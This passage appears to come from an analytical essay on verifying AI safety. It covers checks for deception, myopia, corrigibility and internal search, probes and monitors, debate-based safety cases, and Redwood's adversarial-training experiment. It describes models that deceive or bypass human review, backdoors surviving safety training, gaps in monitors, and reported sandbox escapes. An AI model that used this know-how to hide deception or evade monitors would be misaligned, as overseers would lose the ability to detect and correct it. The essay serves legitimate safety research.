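Hubinger argues that a check for deception shows only that a model is not deceptive yet, and that once a model is deceptive, the checker has to contend with its attempts to hide. He also cites Rice's theorem, but this is a weaker reason not to check for deception directly, because the theorem rules out only a test that is always correct for every program, and it also applies to many precursors of deception.

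In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger turned this idea into a kind of mathematical induction. Developers would first find a class of models that can do everything people need but never act deceptively. They would check that an early model, still too weak to deceive anyone, belongs to this class, and then train it in a way that always keeps it in the class, so the check would never have to work on a deceptive model. Hubinger guessed that developing the check would be the hardest part.

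Hubinger suggested that the model could use the checking tools to supervise its own further training. Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter, pointed out that at some stage the next version will be capable of deception, and the tools are only supposed to work on models that are not deceptive. Something else would have to guarantee that the next version is honest before anyone could trust the check. Hubinger's plan handles this only if his buffer condition holds, meaning that no single training step can take a model from inside the class to deception.

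Hubinger also prefers properties of a model's mechanism to properties of its behaviour, because he thinks the only way to verify behaviour is to test every input. That claim is too strong, since the proof about the car's maximum speed covered every input without testing any. But nobody has a comparable proof about whether a large language model manipulates people, so the candidates below all require a checker to look inside the model.

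### No deceptive reasoning

A model is non-deceptive if it never chooses what to say or do in order to make someone believe something the model considers false. To check this, an overseer would have to find out what the model believes, what it expects its output to make its audience believe, and whether it chose that output in order to mislead them.

*Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* distinguishes deceptive alignment from deception in general, either of which such a check might target. A deceptively aligned model pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. But a system pursuing almost any goal among people will sometimes do better by deceiving them, whether or not it is pretending to be aligned. A check for a hidden long-term plan could therefore miss a sales assistant that lies only because it has learned that lying helps it sell.

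An honest model can still cause a catastrophe. The coding agent that loosened the safety thresholds on an electricity grid could have recorded every change accurately in a log that nobody read. A model could also give a terrorist a correct recipe for a pathogen.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, describes a model that deceives people without any single thought that looks deceptive. The model sends experiments to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to abandon any thought that resembles deception. Human operators review long instructions, which causes delays. The model can't reason directly about how to avoid the review, but it can notice that the delays depend on how long and unusual the instructions are. When its thoughts about this keep stalling, it translates the problem into an abstract network in which the operators are nodes and numbers represent their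 tendency to check its work. It solves this like a routing problem, and the solution is to send the instructions on a particular weekday after about a dozen smaller requests.

Soares says his story is implausibly detailed and does not expect real systems to reason in quite this way. He claims that deception often helps a system reach its goals, and that a system good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover this one. It can be trained to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts without losing much ability, but never looking at a problem from another angle would cripple it. He considers the problem solvable in principle, either by making deception useless to the model or by ensuring that its ways of thinking never combine to produce deception. He thinks the second approach would take a much deeper understanding of models than its supporters expect.

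Defining "deceive" also requires judgments about values. A doctor who calls an injection painless, a novelist, and a teacher who simplifies an equation all say things they know to be false, and we would want a checker to pass them. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that a definition precise enough to catch every trick would require a detailed understanding of what people want, which is "almost the alignment problem itself". This supports premise 3 for an exact definition of deception. The paper proposes to avoid the difficulty with an over-approximation, a broader property that excludes deception along with some harmless behaviour.

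### Myopia

The broader property it proposes is myopia. A myopic model does whatever is best by its own standards at the present step and never gives anything up now for a later benefit. Deceiving its developers would usually involve such a sacrifice, because the model would have to behave well in training, against its own goal, to pursue that goal afterwards.

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests this idea with a button. An agent that presses it gets 1 point in the present episode and loses 10 in the next. A far-sighted agent refrains, as a deceptive model would, so the researchers want an agent that always presses. Giving the agent no interest in future episodes seems to be enough, but it may still refrain for two reasons:

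- **It reasons about its predecessors.** The agents in different episodes think alike. If they all press, each one gets 1 point and loses 10 because of the one before, for a total of −9. If none of them presses, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose will therefore not press.
- **It does not know when it is.** Suppose that pressing costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts the chance of being past that step at more than 10% expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. In the same way, a model unsure whether it is in training or deployment might behave deceptively for the sake of the present step.

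A myopic model can also be dangerous without any deception. Demski observed that a system that looks only one second ahead would still use up everything on Earth in the first half of that second if doing so served its goal in the other half. A short horizon is safe only if nothing terrible can happen within it, and working out how short it must be takes knowledge of the world. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a model is myopic can never fully establish that it is safe. The paper describes the worst of these goals as unlikely to emerge from training, but this is a prediction about training and does not follow from the definition of myopia.

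*LCDT* defines myopia more strictly, by how an agent models causes. An ordinary planner accounts for how its action will affect everything that follows, but an LCDT agent decides as though its action could not influence any decision by another agent, including its own future self. It therefore has no reason to mislead its overseer. In one test problem, an agent gains 1 point if it misbehaves under supervision and 4 if it waits until nobody is watching, but it cannot tell which situation it is in. An ordinary planner will often wait. The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does under supervision makes any difference, so it always misbehaves, and its developers catch it in training.

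This agent's safety greatly limits what it can do. For example, it would not ask a person to open a door, because it believes that asking has no effect. Its guarantee also depends on a world model that labels every agent as an agent. If the model represents a person as an unlabelled collection of cells, the LCDT agent can plan to manipulate those cells like any other machinery. Although the definition does not list disasters, applying it requires deciding what counts as an agent. A checker would have to confirm both that the agent ignores its influence on labelled agents and that the labels are right.

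### Imitating an idealised overseer

A model that ignores the future seems unable to run a company or design a vaccine. Hubinger proposes having it imitate something that does consider the future. His usual example is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The model's only aim is to produce the output that HCH would produce. It may reason about distant consequences to work out what HCH would say, but it does not try to cause any of them.

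Yudkowsky objected that this does not remove the far-sighted part. If a system designs a machine that works as intended for days, something in the system has selected for effects that extend over days, whatever goals its components have. Another commenter, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf without endorsing every claim, said that a model that faithfully imitates a far-sighted process will copy any deception in it, while a model that imitates the process too crudely to copy the deception will probably lose the useful planning as well. A filter that kept the good planning and removed the bad would have to distinguish the two, and would be as complicated as human values.

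Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and replied that developers should imitate a process that isn't deceptive, such as HCH, which would be far too inefficient to run directly. This is a fair answer to the charge that myopia adds nothing, because a myopic imitator has no plan of its own to hide. But myopia is then sufficient only in combination with a safe target, and checking for myopia doesn't establish that the target is safe. Developers now need the knowledge of values that premise 3 requires in order to choose what to imitate. Hubinger also conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for the most demanding tasks, and suggested more powerful targets that would need their own safety arguments.

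The choice of target matters in practice for language models, because developers first train them to predict text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model that chooses each output only because it is the best prediction, never to make later text easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do that. But if it estimates that a malign AI probably wrote the document it is given, it will continue the document as that AI would.

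Developers can try to prevent this by describing a trustworthy author in the prompt. But Hubinger and colleagues explain that a prompt can give the model only what someone observed, not what is true. The model may treat a page that appears to come from a careful researcher in a future year as the work of an AI posing as one. A checker would have to find out which author the model is predicting, as well as whether the model is myopic.

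Developers can also make the training process myopic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so an agent rewarded for passing its own tests will learn to write easy ones. *MONA*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that removes this credit. An overseer judges how promising each step looks for the future, and the agent learns from that judgment without credit for what happens later. David Lindner, who worked on the method, explained on AXRP that training does not reinforce a step the overseer rates below the alternatives, even if the step would have set up a successful cheat. In the paper's experiments, MONA prevented multi-step cheats that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, without the researchers having to detect them.

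This property is unusually easy to verify, because a program could check the training code to confirm that no later reward reaches an earlier step. But it is a property of the training, not of the model's reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking, and a model that was already far-sighted before this training might remain so. The overseer's approval must also be sound, because approving a dangerous step trains the agent to take it.

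### Corrigibility

A corrigible model lets people change it or switch it off. Hubinger (2019) examines what two versions of corrigibility would look like inside a model.

Christiano proposed *act-based corrigibility*, in which the model respects people's short-term preferences, including those about how to modify it. He hopes that this property would be self-correcting, because people would prefer a more corrigible model, and a model that roughly respects their preferences would help them make it more so. A checker would have to find something inside the model that refers to what the person wants, and a disposition to trust the person's own view of this over the model's first guess. Hubinger warns that such a reference is delicate, because a model that points to something slightly different will pursue that instead. He admitted in a comment that he had no definition of act-based corrigibility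 that satisfied him.

*Indifference corrigibility* requires less, only that the model is indifferent to whether people switch it off. Hubinger compares this to a *stop gradient*, an instruction that prevents the training signal from passing through part of a network. The model could predict that someone will press the off switch, but it would not choose actions for their effect on that prediction. He thinks a checker might find such a barrier in a model that plans using an internal picture of the world. Such barriers may be common, because a sensible agent keeps its picture accurate by updating it, not by changing the world.

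Neither version excludes catastrophe. A model that is indifferent to being switched off can still release a poison before anyone switches it off. It might also write a program to carry out its plan, and that program might resist being switched off. Hubinger suggests that the checker could require every plan the model makes to contain the same barrier, which would extend the check to everything the model builds.

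A model with act-based corrigibility will help its user do something terrible if the user wants to. The researcher Wei Dai raised a less obvious case. People want to stay in control, but someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument from their AI may have lost control without realising it. A model that protected only the person's own idea of control would not prevent this. To prevent it, the model would need an account of which influences leave people in control, and that account is partly a theory of values. The same is true of an account of "correction". If a hacker steals the developers' passwords and orders the model to change its goals, a model that obeys is corrigible toward the wrong person, and no mechanism inside the model defines who the right person is.

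Wei Dai also doubted that such a model would be competitive. If rival AI systems pursue whatever short-term aims best serve their owners' long-term goals, a system limited to its owner's understanding of those aims may fall behind.

### No internal search

Under the last candidate, which makes no reference to people, a checker could require that a model never reason by generating options, comparing them against a goal and picking the best. Without such a search, the model could not find a clever route to a catastrophe.

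The difficulty is defining "search". In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski writes that the usual definition is too vague for a proof, and looks for stand-ins that researchers can state exactly. He calls a stand-in *tight* if it covers more than necessary, as a sound over-approximation does, so that excluding it is certain to exclude the danger. A strong guarantee that a model is as accurate in use as in training would be tight, but even a very low error rate could allow one error at a critical moment. Weighting errors by their importance would fix that, but would again require deciding which moments matter.

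Another stand-in is a limit on how large or complicated the model may be. Such a limit could exclude models that search if searching required extra machinery for goals and plans. Demski argues that a model trained to predict text already has to describe agents with goals and plans, because people are such agents and write about them. The model may be able to reuse that description without becoming much larger or more complicated.

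A limit on computing time does no better. The simplest kind of model that doesn't search is a table that lists an answer for every possible input. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, such a table needs about a trillion entries, while an algorithm that works out the answer may need only a few thousand operations. A strict limit on the total number of operations would therefore favour the algorithm, which may include a search. Limiting how fast the running time grows with the amount of output would not help either. People take roughly the same time to produce each new word, so that limit would permit something as intelligent as a person. A system that runs for years, such as one that controls air traffic, could also spread a long, dangerous calculation over that time.

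A model can satisfy the definition and still cause a catastrophe as part of a larger system. Suppose a network contains no search and only estimates how well a given plan will work. If the software around it generates a million plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate, the system as a whole is searching. A checker must also read the surrounding program, which is easier than checking the network. Training matters too, because it is a search over models, and it can produce a table of fixed responses that happens to contain a disastrous one.

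Of the four candidates, this one needs the least information about values. A checker would look for a pattern of computation and would not need to know what the model's options were about. Requiring this property would probably make models less useful. One commenter on Hubinger's work asked how a model could accurately predict Apple's share price on the day of a new product without working out whether Apple's engineers had solved a particular technical problem. Working that out might itself require a search for solutions. If every strong predictor searches, a ban on search excludes most of what people want from advanced AI.

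### Reading a model's reasoning in practice

Current tools look for evidence of particular kinds of reasoning, usually deception, but do not prove that such reasoning is absent. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe how developers could use a detector of deceptive intent in safety tests, during deployment or in training, and think that even a slightly informative one could reduce risk. That standard is reasonable for one safeguard among several, but it is much weaker than verification. If a detector catches 99% of deceptive answers, a model's first attempt still has a 1% chance of going undetected, and one undetected attempt may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

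*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) explains why a deception detector should read a model's internal state. A deceptive model will design its output to look honest, for example by disguising a security hole in code or giving plausible reasons for a wrong answer. A linear probe multiplies the numbers inside the network by learned weights and adds up the results into a score. The calculation is simple enough for anyone to verify, but the evidence that a high score means deception comes from examples. The paper notes that the models it tested were not yet capable of sophisticated deception, so success on them would not show how the method performs on models that are.

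Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. But nothing guarantees that the written reasoning includes everything that led to the answer. Even a checker that could read every internal state a model can put into words would need a reason to believe that no dangerous planning happens in the remaining states.

Researchers can measure progress by planting a known goal in a model and counting how often auditors find it. Hubinger favoured automated auditing in 2021 to start developing the check his plan needs. But a high success rate would apply only to the kinds of goal researchers know how to plant. A commenter on his earlier work questioned whether future models will have a separate world model, search procedure and goal for a checker to find, because there are probably many ways to think intelligently that don't have these separate parts.

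### Training against the check

Developers who have a detector will want to train the model not to trigger it. The model can learn this either by losing the bad property or by keeping it in a form the detector misses.

Suppose a company trains 1,000 models, 100 of which are deceptive, and has a detector that flags 90 of the deceptive models and no honest ones. The company could discard the 90 flagged models or retrain each one until the detector no longer flags it. Suppose retraining makes half of them honest and teaches the other half to avoid detection.

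| What the company does with the 90 models | Models left | Deceptive models left | Share deceptive | Models the detector still flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 910 | 10 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Retrains them until they pass | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 0 |

The detector shows the same success in both cases, but retraining leaves more than five times as many deceptive models. The split between honest and hidden models is assumed, and nobody knows the real one. Retraining is still tempting because in practice a company trains one very expensive model and does not want to throw it away.

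Christiano gave a similar warning about tools for looking inside models. After many rounds of selection, training might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they cannot. He advised developers who lack great confidence in their tools to treat even a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than just train the failure away.

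When a commenter raised this objection to his proposal, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, he argued, the model would not be deliberately deceiving the check, and the only danger would be that training exploits accidental errors in it. He considered that an ordinary problem of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training signal, and thought researchers could solve it. He hoped to do so by checking an easily verified condition such as myopia.

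This reply is a good reason to check for a precursor rather than for deception, but it does not make the errors harmless. Training can exploit a flaw in a check without any intent, as happens when models learn to cheat on coding tests. If the check for myopia is flawed, training may produce a model that passes it without being myopic, and that model may then become deceptive and still pass. The reply also depends on developers starting to check early enough. Hubinger's argument is strongest for a network that developers check from the start of training, and weaker for a capable language model that they begin to check only after it has learned a lot about people and about how developers train AI.

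## Replacing the single mechanical check with judgment or several partial checks

The dilemma concerns one property that a program can check. Instead of relying on such a property, developers can let a human or AI judge decide what is acceptable, so that nobody has to write the property down. They can also combine several checks, none of which would be sufficient alone.

### Three ways round a missing specification

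Christiano thinks a strong enough overseer could recognise a malign failure from a system's input and output, even if nobody can define one. The goal is then a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic. He describes three ways to verify this without a written specification, which differ in how they use the overseer.

The simplest approach is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification, because a verifier needs something it can run on any input and it can't run a person. The difficulty then lies in getting this model right. But the model can be very slow, since the finished system doesn't have to run it. Suppose a power station needs a new instruction every second, and a model of a careful engineer takes an hour to judge one. The model would be too slow to consult during operation, but a verifier could use it beforehand to establish that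 a fast controller never issues an instruction the model would reject.

*Amplification* builds a stronger overseer from many copies of a weaker one. If a person can reliably judge one page of a plan, a hundred copies of a trusted model of that person could judge a hundred pages, and further copies could combine their verdicts. Developers could verify a fast model against this group, build a more capable group from copies of the fast model, and repeat. Every step has to preserve the guarantee, and if each had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that it survives ten steps would be about 90%. Developers also need a trusted model to start with. Christiano suggests making this model easier to produce by restricting it to a small range of questions, using weaker models, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

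The last proposal relies on an adversary that searches for catastrophic inputs and an external catastrophe-checker that judges what it finds. A failed search normally proves little, so Christiano would give the adversary more freedom than reality allows. Suppose a controller reads a number *a* between 0 and 1, calculates *c* = 10*a*, and sets a speed of 30*a* − 2*c*. Its real top speed is 10. The adversary, however, can choose any *c* between 0 and 10, regardless of *a*. Because the formula is linear, it only has to try the four combinations of extreme values for *a* and *c*, and the highest speed it can reach is 30. If speeds up to 30 are safe, so is every speed the controller can set. This over-approximation is sound, but it gives a false alarm whenever the speed limit is between 10 and 30.

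These attacks are easy to judge when the rule is a speed limit. A catastrophe-checker based on human judgment would have to judge situations that cannot occur, such as a controller whose internal numbers contradict each other, and it is unclear how a person should judge them. Christiano accepts that the result would have a "subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate.

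### What the judge has to know

In all three proposals, the judge must have the knowledge that premise 3 requires, which is the ability to recognise which outcomes are terrible and which actions lead to them. Nobody has to write this knowledge down, so premise 4 is less of an obstacle. An experienced pharmacist, for example, can spot a dangerous prescription without being able to list every rule that would forbid it. But a program cannot establish that the judge is right, and using a judge has drawbacks that using a formula does not.

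One problem with relying on judgment is the time each query takes. The commenter who discussed verification with Christiano suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. If a person spends a minute on each case, a million cases would take about eight working years, and a trillion would take about eight million.

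AI judges are much cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI monitors its most capable models with classifiers that inspect their internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The added cost is modest because the monitors judge only what a model does, while a worst-case guarantee has to cover everything it might do. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe that takes only one action.

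Judges also make mistakes they cannot notice. Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, imagines Amazon hiring a robot as its chief executive. The company wants to reward decisions that increase its long-run profit, but it may be no better at recognising those decisions than at making them. Christiano believes his techniques are much more likely to work if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model it judges, and hopes that amplification can maintain that advantage. Without it, a model could give the judge a persuasive but false account of an action's effects, and more judgments of the same kind would not expose the error.

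Finally, a judge's verdicts cover only the cases it has seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing evaluations had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from them before restoring limited access. That response is sensible when people can survive the failure, but to exclude a catastrophe, someone would have to extend the judge's verdicts correctly to every new case before it arose.

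### Redwood's experiment with injuries

In their 2022 experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ziegler and colleagues treated fictional injuries as the catastrophe, choosing something that only people could judge. Ziegler told Filan that researchers with an automated checker might be tempted to use it far more often than they could in a realistic setting.

A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which counted as a catastrophe if it introduced a new injury. A classifier scored each suggested sentence, and the software kept drawing suggestions until one scored as safe enough. A classifier that rejected everything would never have let an injury through, so the researchers also measured how filtering affected the quality of the writing. On this task, the filter was competitive even when set to reject more than half of the suggestions. Human raters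 preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

The researchers then attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the failures they found. Contractors wrote passages by hand, watching the classifier's score change as they edited. GPT-3 paraphrased existing examples, and people checked whether the new versions still contained an injury. Other contractors used a tool that helped them find words to change.

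Before this training, the researchers estimated that about 0.003% of filtered sentences on ordinary prompts contained an injury, compared with about 2.5% of the original data. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. The low failure rate on ordinary prompts was therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would withstand a deliberate search.

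Ziegler and colleagues reported that adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a failure with the tool, to 26 minutes, and tripled the time they needed without it. On ordinary prompts, the estimated failure rate fell to 0.002%, but the difference could be due to chance. Even at that rate, a service that wrote a million sentences would produce about 20 with a new injury.

The team later said its original announcement had been too positive about somewhat weak results. Ziegler called them "a little bit disappointing" and thought other kinds of attack would probably still work. The classifier had only about 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the experiment does not show how well a much larger one would do today. Even so, it suggests that recognizing a seemingly narrow catastrophe can take a lot of knowledge. One of the researchers thought a more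 clearly defined task would help, because this one required the classifier to understand thousands of ways someone could get hurt.

Later work has not solved the reliability problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Developers still use classifiers, but as one protection among several.

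### A judge assisted by debate

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues try to help human judges assess a system that knows more than the judges do.

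The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. Its developers train it through debates between two AI systems, a prover that breaks an answer into smaller claims and an estimator that assigns a probability to each. The debate follows one branch of the argument down to a claim simple enough for a simulated human judge to assess. Ideally, the result matches what the debaters would reach by exploring every branch and consulting a judge at the end of each, which would take far too many resources.

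The judge still supplies much of the knowledge, but has to assess only small claims. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgments, which removes some of the difficulty. Their safety case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy | Training has stopped producing improvements | A way to show that the debaters are not avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
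| At such an equilibrium, only a small fraction of answers are wrong | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Evidence that small changes in the probabilities don't change the result, and that judges make few systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low in use | Debates and retraining continue during deployment | A substitute for retraining where a few errors would be disastrous |
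| That error rate is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome | Experts work out how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance against subtle sabotage and threats the experts overlooked |

The first two claims have the largest gaps. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to obtain robust guarantees that a debater has explored its best strategies. They also provide no evidence that small changes in probability won't matter. This second gap may affect usefulness more than safety, because their preferred form of debate gives no answer when the result is unstable. They expect getting good human judgments to be among the hardest parts.

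The other two claims are easier to defend in the chosen setting, but neither extends to catastrophes that need only a few bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them are bad. Even if it chooses the worst moments, it can take at most 20 bad actions, so it cannot carry out sabotage that takes 50. If a single action were enough for a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would not help, and the error rate would have to be below one in 2,000 to protect one run and below one in two million to protect a thousand runs.

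Buhl and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They hope developers could use a carefully confined system for research that makes later, more dangerous systems safe. They also suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes any, which might reduce the error rate further.

One proposal is to run the final debate on the research paper several times and use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition would catch errors that a judge makes at random. But if every simulated judge had the same bias, a paper written to exploit that bias could pass every time.

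### When several checks share a gap

Whether extra checks help depends on how their gaps overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 catastrophic options and each of three checks misses 100 of them:

| How the gaps overlap | Options that pass all three checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks miss the same options | 100 | 10% |
| The checks miss options independently | 1, on average | 0.1% |
| No option is in all three gaps | 0 | 0% |

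Three checks that each miss 10% of cases together miss only 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%) if their gaps are independent. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

Even independent gaps offer limited protection against a search, which needs only one option that passes. If each option has a 0.1% chance of passing all three checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* options passes is 1 − 0.999ᴺ:

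| Catastrophic options (*N*) | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Six independent checks would bring the chance for 10,000 options down to about 1%, but a larger search would raise it again.

The danger also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a system has to try options in the real world without knowing which will pass, its first attempt has a 99.9% chance of triggering a check, and people can then shut it down. It gets many more chances in training if developers just correct each failure and continue. A system that can work out where the gaps in the checks are before it acts can get past them on its first attempt.

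Dung and Mai describe a case in which several safety methods shared a weakness. In an experiment published in 2024, Hubinger and other researchers gave language models a *backdoor*, which made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Three standard methods (training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training) failed to remove it, even together. All three correct the behaviour that a model shows during training, so a backdoor can survive them all if its trigger never appears in that training.

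In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, monitoring caught a failure of containment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and reached the live internet. The mistake did not affect the monitors watching the model's internal activity, reasoning and use of tools, and they flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

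The same two protections can share a gap for faster actions. If a model needed only five minutes online to do irreversible harm, an alert after 15 would not prevent it. Slower attacks leave more time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what had gone wrong, so the replay is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has seen.

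Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One shared failure mode is a developer's unwillingness to sacrifice other goals for safety. Even if three checks fail for unrelated technical reasons, a company could drop all of them to release a product sooner. The comparison covered methods that shape a model through training or design. It left out monitoring and other controls on imperfect models, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work differently.

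### How OpenAI combines partial arguments

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that a safety case for AI is harder to make rigorous than one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity developers have not seen before.

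The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details:

- Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environments.
- They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, then close the gaps these attacks reveal.
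- They should store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines also recommend keeping a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide misbehaviour from the monitors that read that reasoning. This makes alignment training and monitoring less likely to fail together. Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that such precautions may help more than adding another safeguard with the same weakness as the existing ones.

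The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the combined approach to deployment inside and outside the company. OpenAI now uses safety cases, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient.

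People make that assessment by judgment rather than by running a program. A safety case can combine a proof about the sandbox, a measured detection rate for the monitor and an expert's opinion about likely attacks, but someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is sufficient. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear, checkable argument that ideally limits the probability of catastrophe. This is a lower standard than a worst-case guarantee, and the risk accumulates across models. If each new model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, fifty models would together have about a 5% chance of causing one.

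### Whether several checks are one complicated property

Three properties joined by "and" make a single property:

*A*(*M*) = *A*₁(*M*) ∧ *A*₂(*M*) ∧ *A*₃(*M*)

If a program can check each part, it can check the whole. The repaired version of premise 1 covers every property, however complicated, that a program can check and competitive systems can have, so it covers the combined property too. Replacing one property with several does not escape the dilemma by definition.

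Combining several checks does weaken the evidence for premise 1, which comes mostly from examples of particular narrow checks that leave gaps. Those examples do not show that a combination of checks would also leave a gap. The power company's ban on opening circuit breakers still permitted the system to lower the voltage or send a false gas alert. Suppose the company also bans lowering the voltage and sending public messages. None of the three bans mentions homes, boilers or deaths, and a program can enforce all of them. Together they exclude every deadly strategy on the company's list but still allow the system to pay factories to close, which was the best harmless strategy.

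It is hard to show that the list was complete. Buhl and colleagues face the same problem when they divide the possible harm from their research agent into false papers, malicious code and escape. They add a separate claim that they have missed nothing, which they would support with expert analysis. The power company could add a boundary property that limits the system to a fixed set of controls, and then examine each control and how they interact, but it would still need to know whether one of the factories makes oxygen for hospitals.

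The people who argue that *A* implies *S* therefore need the knowledge that premise 3 requires, but the program that enforces the rules does not. They can also forbid any action they are unsure about. This makes the task easier than predicting every consequence while the system is running, but the argument is only as good as their knowledge of how catastrophes happen.

Forbidding doubtful actions also rules out more useful options as checks are added. If each check independently rejects 10% of harmless options, three checks let through about 73% of them and ten let through about 35%. Each new check has to narrow the remaining gap enough to justify the useful options it removes, and a company under competitive pressure may decide that it does not.
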